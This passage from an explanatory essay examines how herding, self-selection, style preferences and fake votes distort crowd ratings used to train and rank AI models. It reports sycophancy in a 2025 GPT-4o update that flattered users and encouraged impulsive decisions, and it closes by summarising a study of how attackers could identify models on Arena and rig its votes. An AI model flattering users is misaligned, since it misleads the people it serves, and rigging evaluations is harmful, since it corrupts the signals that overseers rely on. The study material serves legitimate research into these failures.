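Some of that evidence comes from Hacker News, a site for technology stories. Stoddard recorded its rankings every ten minutes for nearly two weeks in 2014. A story enters the main ranking when its score passes a threshold. Stoddard selected stories that entered with exactly three votes, within half an hour of being posted. These stories looked alike to voters, but some entered on the first page and others on a later page, depending mainly on how strong the competing stories were at that moment.

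| Page on which the story entered | Median final score | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | 57 |
| Second | 5 | 20 |
| Third | 4 | 4 |

Herding on the displayed score can't have started this gap, because all the stories displayed the same score. It may have widened the gap later, once the front-page stories had higher scores. No one assigned the stories to pages at random, so a quiet hour with weak rivals might also have been an hour with unusual voters. But the first page's advantage remained large after Stoddard adjusted for the time and day of posting.

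An experiment on Stack Overflow, the largest of the Stack Exchange sites, is closer to the data that developers use. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,856 new questions from 2022, some of which they had randomly given one or two anonymous upvotes. The upvoted questions got more views but did not attract further upvotes. About 65% of them received a new answer within four weeks, compared with 56% of the others.

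Wachs and colleagues conclude that this rules out a cascade of votes, which is slightly too strong. The estimated effect of the false upvote was close to zero, but the margin of error includes a gain of up to about 0.02 votes. Untouched questions gained only 0.07 votes on average during the four weeks, so that would be an increase of roughly a quarter. The experiment could easily have missed a rise of 11%, as on Reddit posts. It also tested questions, while developers make training pairs from answers. It does show that one upvote can bring an item many more readers without starting a run of votes.

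### One set of songs, eight histories

The Music Lab experiments let researchers see how popular the same song would become if different people encountered it first. Nobody can make this comparison for a post on a live site. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site popular with teenagers. Visitors chose a song, listened to it, rated it, and could then download it.

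The experiment ran twice, with new participants each time. In each run, about 1,400 people saw nothing about other people's choices. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, and saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so if a song became a hit in one world and failed in another, its quality could not explain the difference.

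In the first run, each person saw the songs in a random order, and the worlds differed from the control group only in showing download counts. In the second run, the worlds listed songs by popularity, while the control group still saw a random order without counts.

Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds. A song with 5% of downloads in one world and 1% in another has a difference of 4 percentage points. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs are equally popular and close to 1 if one song gets nearly all the downloads.

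In both runs, success was spread more unequally among the songs in every world than in the control group. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the control group. Both effects were stronger in the second run. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

The first run is more useful for separating causes, because visible counts changed the outcome even though songs weren't ranked by popularity. The effects were stronger in the second run, which suggests that ranking adds to the effect of the counts. However, the second run also replaced a grid of songs with a single list, and 74% of its participants were female, compared with 36% in the first, so the difference between the runs can't be attributed to ranking alone.

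Even in the first run, the counts may have worked mainly by directing attention. According to Stoddard, a later analysis by Krumme and colleagues found that the counts affected which songs people played but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. The typical participant played only one of the 48 songs, so most of the selection happened before people heard the songs. In the comment experiment, by contrast, people's opinions seemed to change. When giving training feedback, a labeller who has to read both answers can't skip the one that looks unpopular, so the main effect of the counts in Music Lab wouldn't occur.

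Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, showed people false counts that reversed the songs' true popularity. Among 12,207 participants, most songs gradually earned the popularity that the false counts had given them, which is the effect people rely on when they buy votes. The reversal did not hold for the market as a whole.

### Popularity as a guide to quality

Stoddard's main result is more favourable to crowd votes. The study defines a story's quality as the votes it would receive if every story reached the same number of people and nobody could see the scores. This can't be observed directly, but Stoddard estimated it from the speed at which votes arrived:

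expected votes in ten minutes = exp(position + quality + a × age + b × log(score))

The number of votes varies around this expectation according to a Poisson distribution, which describes how often separate events happen in a fixed period. Because the terms are added inside the exponential, their effects multiply. If a story is twice as attractive as another but half as many people see it, both should collect votes at the same rate. The model can separate the effect of position from that of quality because each story moves through many positions, and many stories pass through each position.

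To check the method, Stoddard fitted a version of the model to the eight Music Lab worlds with visible counts and used it to predict downloads in the control group. The predictions were too low overall, but the proportions between songs were nearly right. On Reddit and Hacker News, the model explained between 52% and 65% of the variation in votes that were not used to fit it.

Estimated quality was a good guide to final scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, was 0.80 on Hacker News, between 0.54 and 0.75 on five Reddit communities, and 0.57 in Music Lab. It was rare for a mediocre story to become a top hit or for an excellent one to end near the bottom.

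This result applies only to stories that got a reasonable amount of attention. Of about 5,000 stories posted to Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 reached the main ranking, and Stoddard could not estimate the quality of the ones that disappeared immediately. A lack of early votes would hurt those stories most. Stoddard also cites a study by Eric Gilbert that found that over half of the popular images on Reddit had been posted there before and ignored. People can post an image again, but a good answer that nobody noticed usually stays at the bottom of its thread.

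The model also separated herding from exposure poorly. On two Reddit communities, its estimates implied that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50, which is absurd, so Stoddard removed the term for the displayed score there. Quality in this study means what voters would like under fair conditions, so a misleading headline that they all enjoy counts as quality. The study therefore supports the reliability of popularity among items that people have seen, but doesn't test its validity.

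### Whether later votes correct early ones

One might expect a large enough crowd to outweigh a lucky start. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, work out when this would happen for average ratings, such as stars for a hotel. In their model, each person has a private opinion r but gives the rating

λ × (average so far) + (1 − λ) × r

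where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the person gives to the crowd. People may have different weights. If these weights are unrelated to people's opinions, the average eventually settles at the true mean, whatever the first ratings were. Otherwise it settles at

true mean − covariance(λ, r) / (1 − average λ)

The covariance is positive if people with high opinions tend to follow the crowd more, and negative if they follow it less. Suppose half the raters privately give a hotel 0.9 out of 1 and give the crowd's average a weight of 0.2, while the other half give the hotel 0.5 and the average a weight of 0.6. The true mean is 0.70, but the covariance is −0.04 and the average weight is 0.4, so the rating settles at 0.77. More ratings won't fix this, because the raters with low opinions keep moving their ratings towards the average. If the weight also depends on the average that people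 see, the rating in a polarised population can settle at either of two values, and the first few raters may determine which.

This work is theoretical, with no new data on real raters, and it concerns averages rather than vote totals. On a ranked site, a low vote total also means an item gets fewer readers and so fewer chances to recover.

### The cost in training labels

Suppose one answer deserves 10 votes and another deserves 11, but the weaker one gets a lucky first upvote that raises its total by 25%. It then has 12.5 votes and wins. A 25% gain reverses any pair in which the weaker answer deserves more than four-fifths of the stronger one's votes. The 25% figure comes from comments with about three votes each, so applying it to higher totals is an extrapolation.

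The harm from the reversal depends on the labelling rule. Under Alibaba's rule, where any lead is a win, the label is now wrong. Anthropic's rule originally gave the weaker answer 3 and the stronger one 4, before any points for acceptance. After the gain both score 4, so the pair drops out of the training data. Under vote-based preference optimisation, the target hardly changes, from 0.52 for the stronger answer to 0.53 for the weaker one. Stanford's time rule prevents the error only if the weaker answer was also the earlier one.

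Random errors matter little over many pairs, so systematic errors are the greater danger. For example, early votes might regularly favour well-known users or answers with confident opening lines. Herding and ranking would then enlarge this small advantage across many threads, and a reward model would learn it as if it reflected quality.

Herding also makes totals less informative. Suppose each of n votes on an answer has variance s², and any two votes have a correlation r that comes from shared influences and not from the answer's quality. The average of these votes has variance (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The average of m independent votes has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the n correlated ones are worth:

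m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Votes cast | Worth at r = 0.01 | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

Even a slight correlation between voters removes most of the advantage of a very large crowd, because the effective number of independent votes can never exceed 1/r, where r is that correlation. If r is 0.1, a thousand votes are about as reliable as ten independent ones, and another million would add almost nothing. The figure of 0.1 is only an illustration, since the experiments on voting do not provide a value for r, and the formula assumes that r is the same for every pair of voters.

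A developer using vote counts could allow for correlation between votes. For a lead of 90 votes to 10, vote-based preference optimisation sets a target of 0.89. If the correlation is 0.1, those 100 votes carry only as much information as 9.2 independent votes, and adjusting for this lowers the target to 0.83.

### Which signals are exposed

Upvotes on Reddit and Stack Exchange can be affected by herding, because voters see the current score, and by exposure effects, because the site uses that score to order the page. Datasets built from these forums have the same problem.

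ChatGPT users who give an answer a thumbs-up see no score, and other users' ratings don't determine where the answer appears. Arena's voters don't see earlier votes on an answer either, and paid labellers don't have to be shown them. The experiments on public scores are therefore not evidence against private thumbs-up ratings or side-by-side votes.

Private voting removes only one cause of correlation. Votes from people who share blind spots can be highly correlated even if none of them sees a score.

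### Hidden scores, random order and corrected votes

The simplest remedy for herding is to hide the score until people have voted. The first Music Lab run is the best test, because the layout was the same with and without download counts. Hiding the counts made success less unequal and more predictable. Glenski and Weninger also describe a comparison by Wu and Huberman of two platforms, one of which hid earlier ratings until after the vote. Opinions followed regular patterns on the platform that hid ratings, but became either neutral or polarised on the one that showed them. This is weaker evidence, since two platforms can differ in many other ways.

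If a site hides scores but still sorts by them, high-scoring posts still get more exposure. Random order avoids this. Lerman and Hogg tested it by asking people to rate stories under several ordering rules. According to Glenski and Weninger, random order gave the least biased ratings but showed people many dull stories, while ordering by popularity gave inconsistent results. Stoddard, however, concludes from the same experiment that ordering by popularity was best at directing attention to good stories.

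Forums have good reason to put popular answers first, because it can make a page more pleasant to read, but it can also make the votes a poor measure of answer quality. A developer who pays people to compare answers doesn't need to sort them by popularity and can randomize the order at almost no cost. A forum could also show answers in random order to a small share of its visitors and pass on only their votes for training.

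Neither remedy helps with the millions of votes already cast. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025) try to correct those votes in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*. Their model uses the order in which votes arrived. It estimates the probability that a vote is positive from the answer's quality, position and relative length, and from the share of earlier votes that were positive. An upvote counts for more if the answer was low on the page, and any vote counts for more if it went against the majority at the time.

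Liu and colleagues applied this correction to 120 Stack Exchange communities and compared the corrected rankings with GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness. In 81% of the communities, the corrected rankings matched those ratings more closely than raw vote totals did. On the politics site, agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Their estimates also suggest that herding is strong on mathematics sites, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on Muchnik and colleagues' finding of no herding in comments on IT and economics.

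An agreement of 0.26 is still low, and GPT-4o is a doubtful standard because it may be biased, for example toward longer answers. The data also leave out people who read an answer without voting. The method assumes that nothing except length affects both an answer's standing and how people vote on it, but an author's reputation could easily affect both. Liu and colleagues did not train a reward model on the corrected votes, so it is unknown whether the correction would improve AI answers.

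## Who votes and what voters reward

Even if a site hid every score, randomized the order of items on every page and caught every dishonest vote, its totals would still come only from people who chose to vote. Those people may have stronger feelings than the majority who don't vote, or tastes that have little to do with whether an answer is right.

### Ratings at the extremes

Ratings on review sites often form a J shape, with many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and few in between. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2018), in *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews*, gathered more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found this pattern on many of them, though more often on some than on others. They attribute it mainly to self-selection, since people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to write a review.

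Buying is also a filter, since people who expect to dislike a product rarely buy it. In an experiment with a music CD, researchers had every participant rate it. 3% gave it five stars, 7% gave it one, and 90% chose something in between. On Amazon, the same CD had J-shaped ratings and a higher average. The experiment removed both the decision to buy and the decision to rate, so it can't show how much each contributes to the difference.

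These studies measured product ratings, not feedback for training AI. The buying filter only loosely resembles what happens with chatbots, where people who dislike the product stop using it. The habit of rating only when one feels strongly probably carries over better, because a thumbs button is as easy to ignore as a review form.

Suppose 1,000 people read an answer, and 300 love it while 700 mildly dislike it. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second vote, the answer gets 30 thumbs-up and 7 thumbs-down. A developer would see 81% approval for an answer that 70% of readers disliked. This error doesn't shrink as more people read the answer.

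Side-by-side comparisons can reduce this problem, depending on when people may opt out. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival to Arena that interrupts users during a chat and asks them to compare two answers. They can skip the comparison only before either answer appears, so their decision to take part can't depend on the answers. LMArena, as Arena called itself until January 2026, tells visitors not to feel pressured to vote if they are unsure. That probably prevents some careless votes, but it also loses some votes on closely matched answers.

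### Arena's voters and their questions

Arena argues that unpaid votes are better because they come from real interest, and that its voters include specialists whom labelling firms could not hire. It gives no figures for how many of its voters are specialists. Interest may well make people read more carefully, but it doesn't give them the knowledge to spot a false proof.

More is known about what voters ask than about who they are. In the 140,000 conversations that LMArena (2025) released from April to July 2025, about a third of the prompts counted as hard. Slightly more than half of the conversations were in English, and the rest were in over 100 other languages.

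About 30% of the votes were on follow-up questions, and one session ran to 118 votes. After each vote, the site brings in two new models and shows both of them the winning answer as part of the conversation. Google's Gemini models did worse in these later rounds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. Two of the Gemini models dropped less when the earlier answer also came from a Gemini model. A follow-up vote therefore partly measures how well a model continues from another model's answer.

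Arena's released data include conversations and votes but no information about the voters. Scale AI publishes figures on its own voters, who are verified users of its chat application and may differ from Arena's. The median age of Scale AI's voters is 31, and 89% have a college degree. About 60% took part in three or fewer comparisons, so the ranking doesn't depend on a few frequent voters.

Voters mostly ask everyday questions. Coding makes up 12% of the prompts and reasoning tasks 4%. Scale AI compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. Thinking helped on difficult prompts, but these were too rare to give it a consistent lead overall. A reward model trained on such votes would learn from few examples of hard problems.

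Averages over voters may also hide large differences between them. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) built a ranking for each of 115 early Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. These rankings had an average rank correlation of only 0.04 with the overall Bradley–Terry ranking. With Elo, a chess rating method that adjusts scores after each contest, the average correlation was 0.43.

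The 0.04 probably exaggerates how much tastes differ. The typical user in the study asked about 59 questions, and there were 20 models, so each model had roughly six contests per user. Rankings from so few votes are erratic, because the Bradley–Terry formula can give a model an enormous score if it won its only two contests. Even the 0.43 mixes real disagreement with noise. Gârbacea and colleagues give margins of error for the average across users, but these don't separate disagreement from noise. Comparing the rankings from each half of a user's votes would be a better test.

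### Style control

In August 2024, readers of Arena's ranking wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini was beating larger ones. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, which then ran the site, tested whether voters were rewarding how answers looked. It added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: answer length and the number of headers, lists and bold phrases.

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄)))

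As before, a and b are the two models' scores. Each z measures how far the two answers differ on one feature, and each c measures how much voters reward that difference. For length, z starts as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so answers of 20 and 40 tokens (word fragments) count as very different, while answers of 500 and 520 count as nearly equal. LMSYS then put the features on a common scale and fitted all the scores and style weights to the votes together. If longer answers win more often whichever model wrote them, the regression credits length and not the models.

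The weight was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer has a 56% chance of beating an equally good rival. If a model wins 60% of its contests against another while writing answers that much longer, style control lowers its expected win rate to 54%.

Formatting seemed to matter more when LMSYS left length out of the regression, and the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Because answers with lists tend to be long, much of voters' apparent preference for lists was a preference for length.

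| Model | Rank on votes alone | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (latest ChatGPT version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Models share a rank when the votes can't separate them. The correction hardly affected the top of the table but made a big difference to small models with an appealing style.

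Scale AI found that its own voters also favored longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The voters also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the delay as a sign of careful thought. OpenAI's o3, whose answers were often in plain text, rose from ninth place to fifth after a correction for formatting alone.

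Tone also affects votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used a language model to sort answers into five tones. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These are raw win rates, so they also reflect which models tend to write cheerfully. In a regression that included length and formatting, tone still had an effect, but a much smaller one than length, and emoji had almost none. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, which LMArena attributes to users who had asked for an insult.

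None of this proves that the voters chose badly. A longer answer may be better because of the explanation it contains, and style control then takes away credit the model earned. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and planned randomised trials to address it. Experiments with planted flaws avoid part of the problem. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers, and those with factual errors were rated higher than those that were too short or ungrammatical. The data vendor Surge AI took answers from Arena's own votes and had people judge them again.

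Style control corrects a ranking, but a developer could also use the same regression in training, by fitting the style weights along with the reward model and leaving those weights out when scoring new answers. This would work only for features that someone has thought to count, and nobody has a simple way to count flattery.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta showed that a company could score highly on Arena by tuning a model to voters' tastes. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the Maverick model on 5 April and advertised an Arena score of 1417. The score belonged to "an experimental chat version", and the announcement didn't explain how this version differed from the model people could download.

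Arena's operators responded three days later in a statement reproduced by the software developer and blogger Willison (2025). They wrote that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of the entry's contests, added the public version to the site and changed their rules. The entry's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). The emoticons probably mattered least, because emoji had little weight in the regression.

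In *Mark Zuckerberg*, the podcaster Patel pointed out to Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the public version was in 35th place by late April. Zuckerberg replied that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version to top the ranking, but that the released model had no such tuning. He added that optimising too much for such rankings had "led us astray", because it had not produced the best product or the most use.

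Zuckerberg had an obvious reason to play down a ranking in which his released model did badly. But his admission that the tuning was easy is credible, since it made Meta look worse. Meta hasn't published what else differed between the two versions, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of style. His remedy was to rely instead on what users of Meta's own assistant say and do, which is also a crowd signal.

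Meta was also accused of training on the questions in standard tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, called this "simply not true", VentureBeat reported. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder, which reported the interview, notes that the use of different models had become public soon after the release. LeCun's account fits the Maverick episode but doesn't support the accusation about test questions.

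As far as anyone has shown, people voted sincerely for the experimental version of Maverick. Arena's rule changes can make companies disclose which version of a model they enter, but they don't change what voters like.

### The GPT-4o update

In the same month, crowd votes contributed to a failure in a product people were using. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it shouldn't have. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Willison quotes a Reddit user's example in which the model called a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius" and encouraged the user to invest $30,000.

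The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that memory made the problem worse in some cases.

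A useful signal can make training favor flattery if it is weighted too heavily. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' clicks, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks make up 30% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, and training starts to favor it. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it actually gives its reward signals.

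OpenAI had several chances to catch the model's sycophancy before release. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the new one. This was a weak check because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, then flattery raises both the model's reward in training and its ratings in the trial.

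The expert testers, who try out each model by hand, were less happy. Some worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their concerns and the positive numbers. It launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. According to Willison, OpenAI later confirmed that the cause was not a line in the old instructions about matching the user's "vibe", which some observers had blamed.

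It is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the model's flattery, because OpenAI made several changes at once and published no version with only one of them removed. Its explanation is also an early assessment by the company responsible. The evidence against using users' approval as a launch test is stronger, because trial users did approve of the model and it was still bad enough that OpenAI withdrew it.

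The case for the experts is weaker than it may look, because OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt the same vague unease about the tone of updates that turned out fine. Users also helped expose the problem, since their feedback was among the signals OpenAI watched over the weekend. People provide more information when they can describe what is wrong than when they can only click thumbs up or thumbs down.

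OpenAI first explained, in a statement Willison also quotes, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user rates an answer about a business plan within seconds, but may need weeks to find out that the plan was hopeless. The company has since promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let poor behaviour block a launch even when user metrics look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

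### Where flattery comes from

Well before the GPT-4o update, researchers suspected that human feedback encouraged sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues studied HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons Anthropic gathered from hired workers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts their finding that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People and reward models sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. Because the HH-RLHF workers were paid, the preference for agreement isn't limited to unpaid voters.

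*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a newer analysis, suggests that this taste is real but modest. It examines HH-RLHF, Arena votes and the Community Alignment dataset, taking account of whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common. The largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate and therefore wasn't flattery.

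Even a modest average preference can have a large effect in training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimisation increases sycophancy when flattering answers are more common among the highest-reward answers than among the model's answers overall. Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a question accept the user's false premise. Training will make this mistake more common if 40% of the highest-reward answers make it, and rarer if only 10% do. Because the effect depends on the highest-reward answers, an average over all pairs can miss the problem.

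*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) challenges the usual explanation that sycophancy comes mainly from preference training. It tracks sycophancy through each stage of training in models whose developers publish every step. Most of it appeared during pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, and during the stage when it learns to imitate written answers. Earlier, Perez and colleagues had found sycophancy in pre-trained models, but a later test on OpenAI's pre-trained models did not find it.

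This doesn't rule out the thumbs signal as a cause. Open models don't train on ChatGPT users' clicks, and GPT-4o had been in use for almost a year before the update, so its original pre-training can't explain why it suddenly got worse in April 2025. A model can pick up the habit from text, and a badly weighted reward can then strengthen it.

Flattery may also accompany qualities that people have good reason to like. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained for warmth gave wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often than before, and 11 points more often when the prompt included the user's belief. These models were trained for warmth deliberately rather than through votes, but Arena's voters favour a positive tone, so training on their votes could push a model in the same direction.

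### Models since the update

Sycophancy persists. In figures that Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. An automatic classifier made these judgements, so the rates depend on its criteria for sycophancy. Still, the higher rates are in areas where a user may badly want agreement and no one can easily check the answer.

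In March 2026 Arena published results from BullshitBench, which tests whether a model challenges a nonsensical question or plays along with it. Across more than 80 models, the rate of clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%. Developers can evidently train a model to object, but the results don't show which of these models were trained on users' votes. Finding out whether such votes make a model more sycophantic would require comparing two versions that differ only in whether they were trained on the votes. OpenAI could have made that comparison with GPT-4o, but its account of the update doesn't include one.

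## Coordinated manipulation of votes and reviews

Some voters and reviewers hide a stake in the result. Researchers have measured this kind of manipulation best on review sites, where a false review can bring in money. Their studies cover product ratings, not feedback for training AI, but they show who cheats and how well a site's checks work.

### Hotels

Well-written fake reviews are hard to tell from real ones. Some researchers train software to recognise fakes by their wording, using examples they paid people to write, but a hotel's manager may write quite differently from a hired stranger who has never seen the building. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, avoided judging individual reviews by comparing two travel sites. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through Expedia in the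 previous six months. Fakes should therefore be more common on TripAdvisor.

The two sites might also attract different travellers, so a simple comparison would prove little. Mayzlin and colleagues asked whether the gap between the sites was wider for hotels that had more reason to cheat, or whose neighbours did. They collected reviews of 2,931 hotels in about 50 American cities in October 2011.

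Small hotel owners would be expected to cheat most, because a false review helps only one hotel, but a company caught posting it may suffer at every hotel it owns. When an executive at an Irish hotel solicited positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel and removed reviews of other hotels in the same group.

Their mathematical model has two competing hotels, each of which can praise itself and disparage the other. At given prices, the amount of false praise that earns a hotel the most profit works out at

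p / (2tδ)

where p is the price, t is how strongly guests prefer one hotel for reasons other than quality, such as location, and δ is the damage to the hotel if someone catches it. Doubling the damage halves the false praise. Guests in this model know that hotels cheat and mark down what they read accordingly. Each hotel still cheats, because if it stopped, guests would go on marking it down. A reward model trained on such ratings would make no such allowance unless its developer built one in.

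On TripAdvisor, an independent hotel with a small owner had an estimated seven more fake positive reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to such an independent had an estimated six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 37 five-star reviews and 30 with one or two stars, so each estimate is about a fifth of the corresponding average. Both estimates are differences between kinds of hotel, so the total number of fake reviews would be higher if large chains also post a few.

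The evidence for false criticism of neighbouring hotels is stronger than the evidence for false praise. Users of TripAdvisor and Expedia may well disagree about independent hotels, but they have little reason to disagree about a hotel because of who owns the one next door. When Mayzlin and colleagues allowed for characteristics such as a hotel's age and class, the estimates for false praise fell by about half, while those for false criticism changed much less. They repeated the analysis with Orbitz in place of Expedia and got similar results, though some effects were smaller.

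Expedia's rule seems to have kept out many fakes, but it also kept out honest guests who had booked elsewhere. The average hotel had 120 reviews on TripAdvisor and 42 on Expedia.

### Restaurants and Amazon products

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied restaurants on Yelp, a review site whose software filters out reviews it classifies as suspicious. Yelp had filtered about 16% of restaurant reviews, and these tended to be more extreme than the rest. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones were more likely to have suspicious praise, and chains were less likely to have it. When a restaurant faced more competition, it received more suspicious criticism.

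Filtered reviews are an imperfect measure of fakes. The software must hide some honest reviews and miss some skilful fakes, and if it filters on extreme ratings, the hidden reviews will tend to be extreme whether or not they are fake. But Luca and Zervas also had data on businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting operation, and these data supported their main results. Together with the hotel study, this makes a good case that small businesses with a lot to gain from their ratings cheat most.

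A third study, *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022), observed private groups on Facebook and other sites where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. The seller pays a customer to buy the product and post a positive review. The researchers recorded by hand which products the sellers were promoting, then tracked those products' ratings and sales on Amazon.

Sellers bought reviews for many kinds of product, including some that already had many reviews and high ratings. Average ratings rose significantly while sellers were buying reviews. After they stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for newer products. This suggests that the sellers were mostly promoting poor products rather than helping good ones get noticed. Sellers may also advertise more while buying reviews, so a rise in sales alone wouldn't prove that the reviews caused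 it. A sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy let the researchers separate the effect of the reviews from that of advertising, and they found that manipulated ratings had a large effect on sales.

These reviewers bought the product, so a rule like Expedia's would not exclude them. It would only make each fake review cost the seller as much as the product does. Similarly, if a chatbot accepted ratings only from paying subscribers, an interested party could buy subscriptions, and would if the influence were worth more than the fees.

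### Bots on social news sites

Fake votes are easier to produce than fake reviews because they require no writing. Someone who buys votes may also gain honest ones, because an early upvote can lead other people to upvote.

Digg, a social news site that once rivalled Reddit, opened a relaunched version to the public on 14 January 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). Two months later the company shut it down and cut its staff to a small team. In *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, attributed the shutdown partly to automated accounts, including AI agents. Digg had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside vendors, but Mezzell wrote that "none of it was enough" and that the site could no longer trust its votes. He also said that people did not want to leave the communities they already had on other sites. *Digg cuts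 jobs after facing AI bot surge* (Singh, 2026), a Reuters report, gives the same two reasons.

It is hard to tell how much the bots contributed, because Mezzell gave no figure for the share of votes that were false, and a company would rather blame bots than a lack of interest in its product. As soon as the site opened, spammers pointed out that links from Digg still counted for a lot in Google's search rankings, so the site was worth manipulating even though it had few users. A forum whose votes helped to train a popular chatbot could likewise attract people who wanted to influence the chatbot, even if hardly anyone read the forum.

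### Vote rigging on Arena

Arena hides the names of the two models until after the vote, which should stop people from voting for a favourite. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that this protection is weak. For most of the models they examined, a simple classifier could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a particular model had written an answer. An attacker could therefore vote for or against that model whenever it appeared.

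Members of Arena's team took part in the study. The researchers simulated attacks on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes so that the real ranking would not be affected. They measured the attacker's effort both by the number of votes cast in contests that involved the target model and by the total number of contests the attacker had to start.

| Change in the target's rank | Votes in the target's contests | All contests started |
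|---|---|---|
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |

The two counts differ so much because the site chooses which models compete. With 129 models and two per contest, a given model appears in about one contest in 65, and the other contests don't help the attacker.

The lower count may be too low. Huang and colleagues assumed that the classifier would wrongly identify another model as the target 5% of the time. The target appears in only 1.6% of contests, so these mistakes would be about three times as common as its real appearances. But the published vote counts are also about 1.6% of the contests started, so they seem to exclude the votes cast by mistake. Including them would at least quadruple the number of votes, but wouldn't change the number of contests, which determines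 most of an attacker's work.

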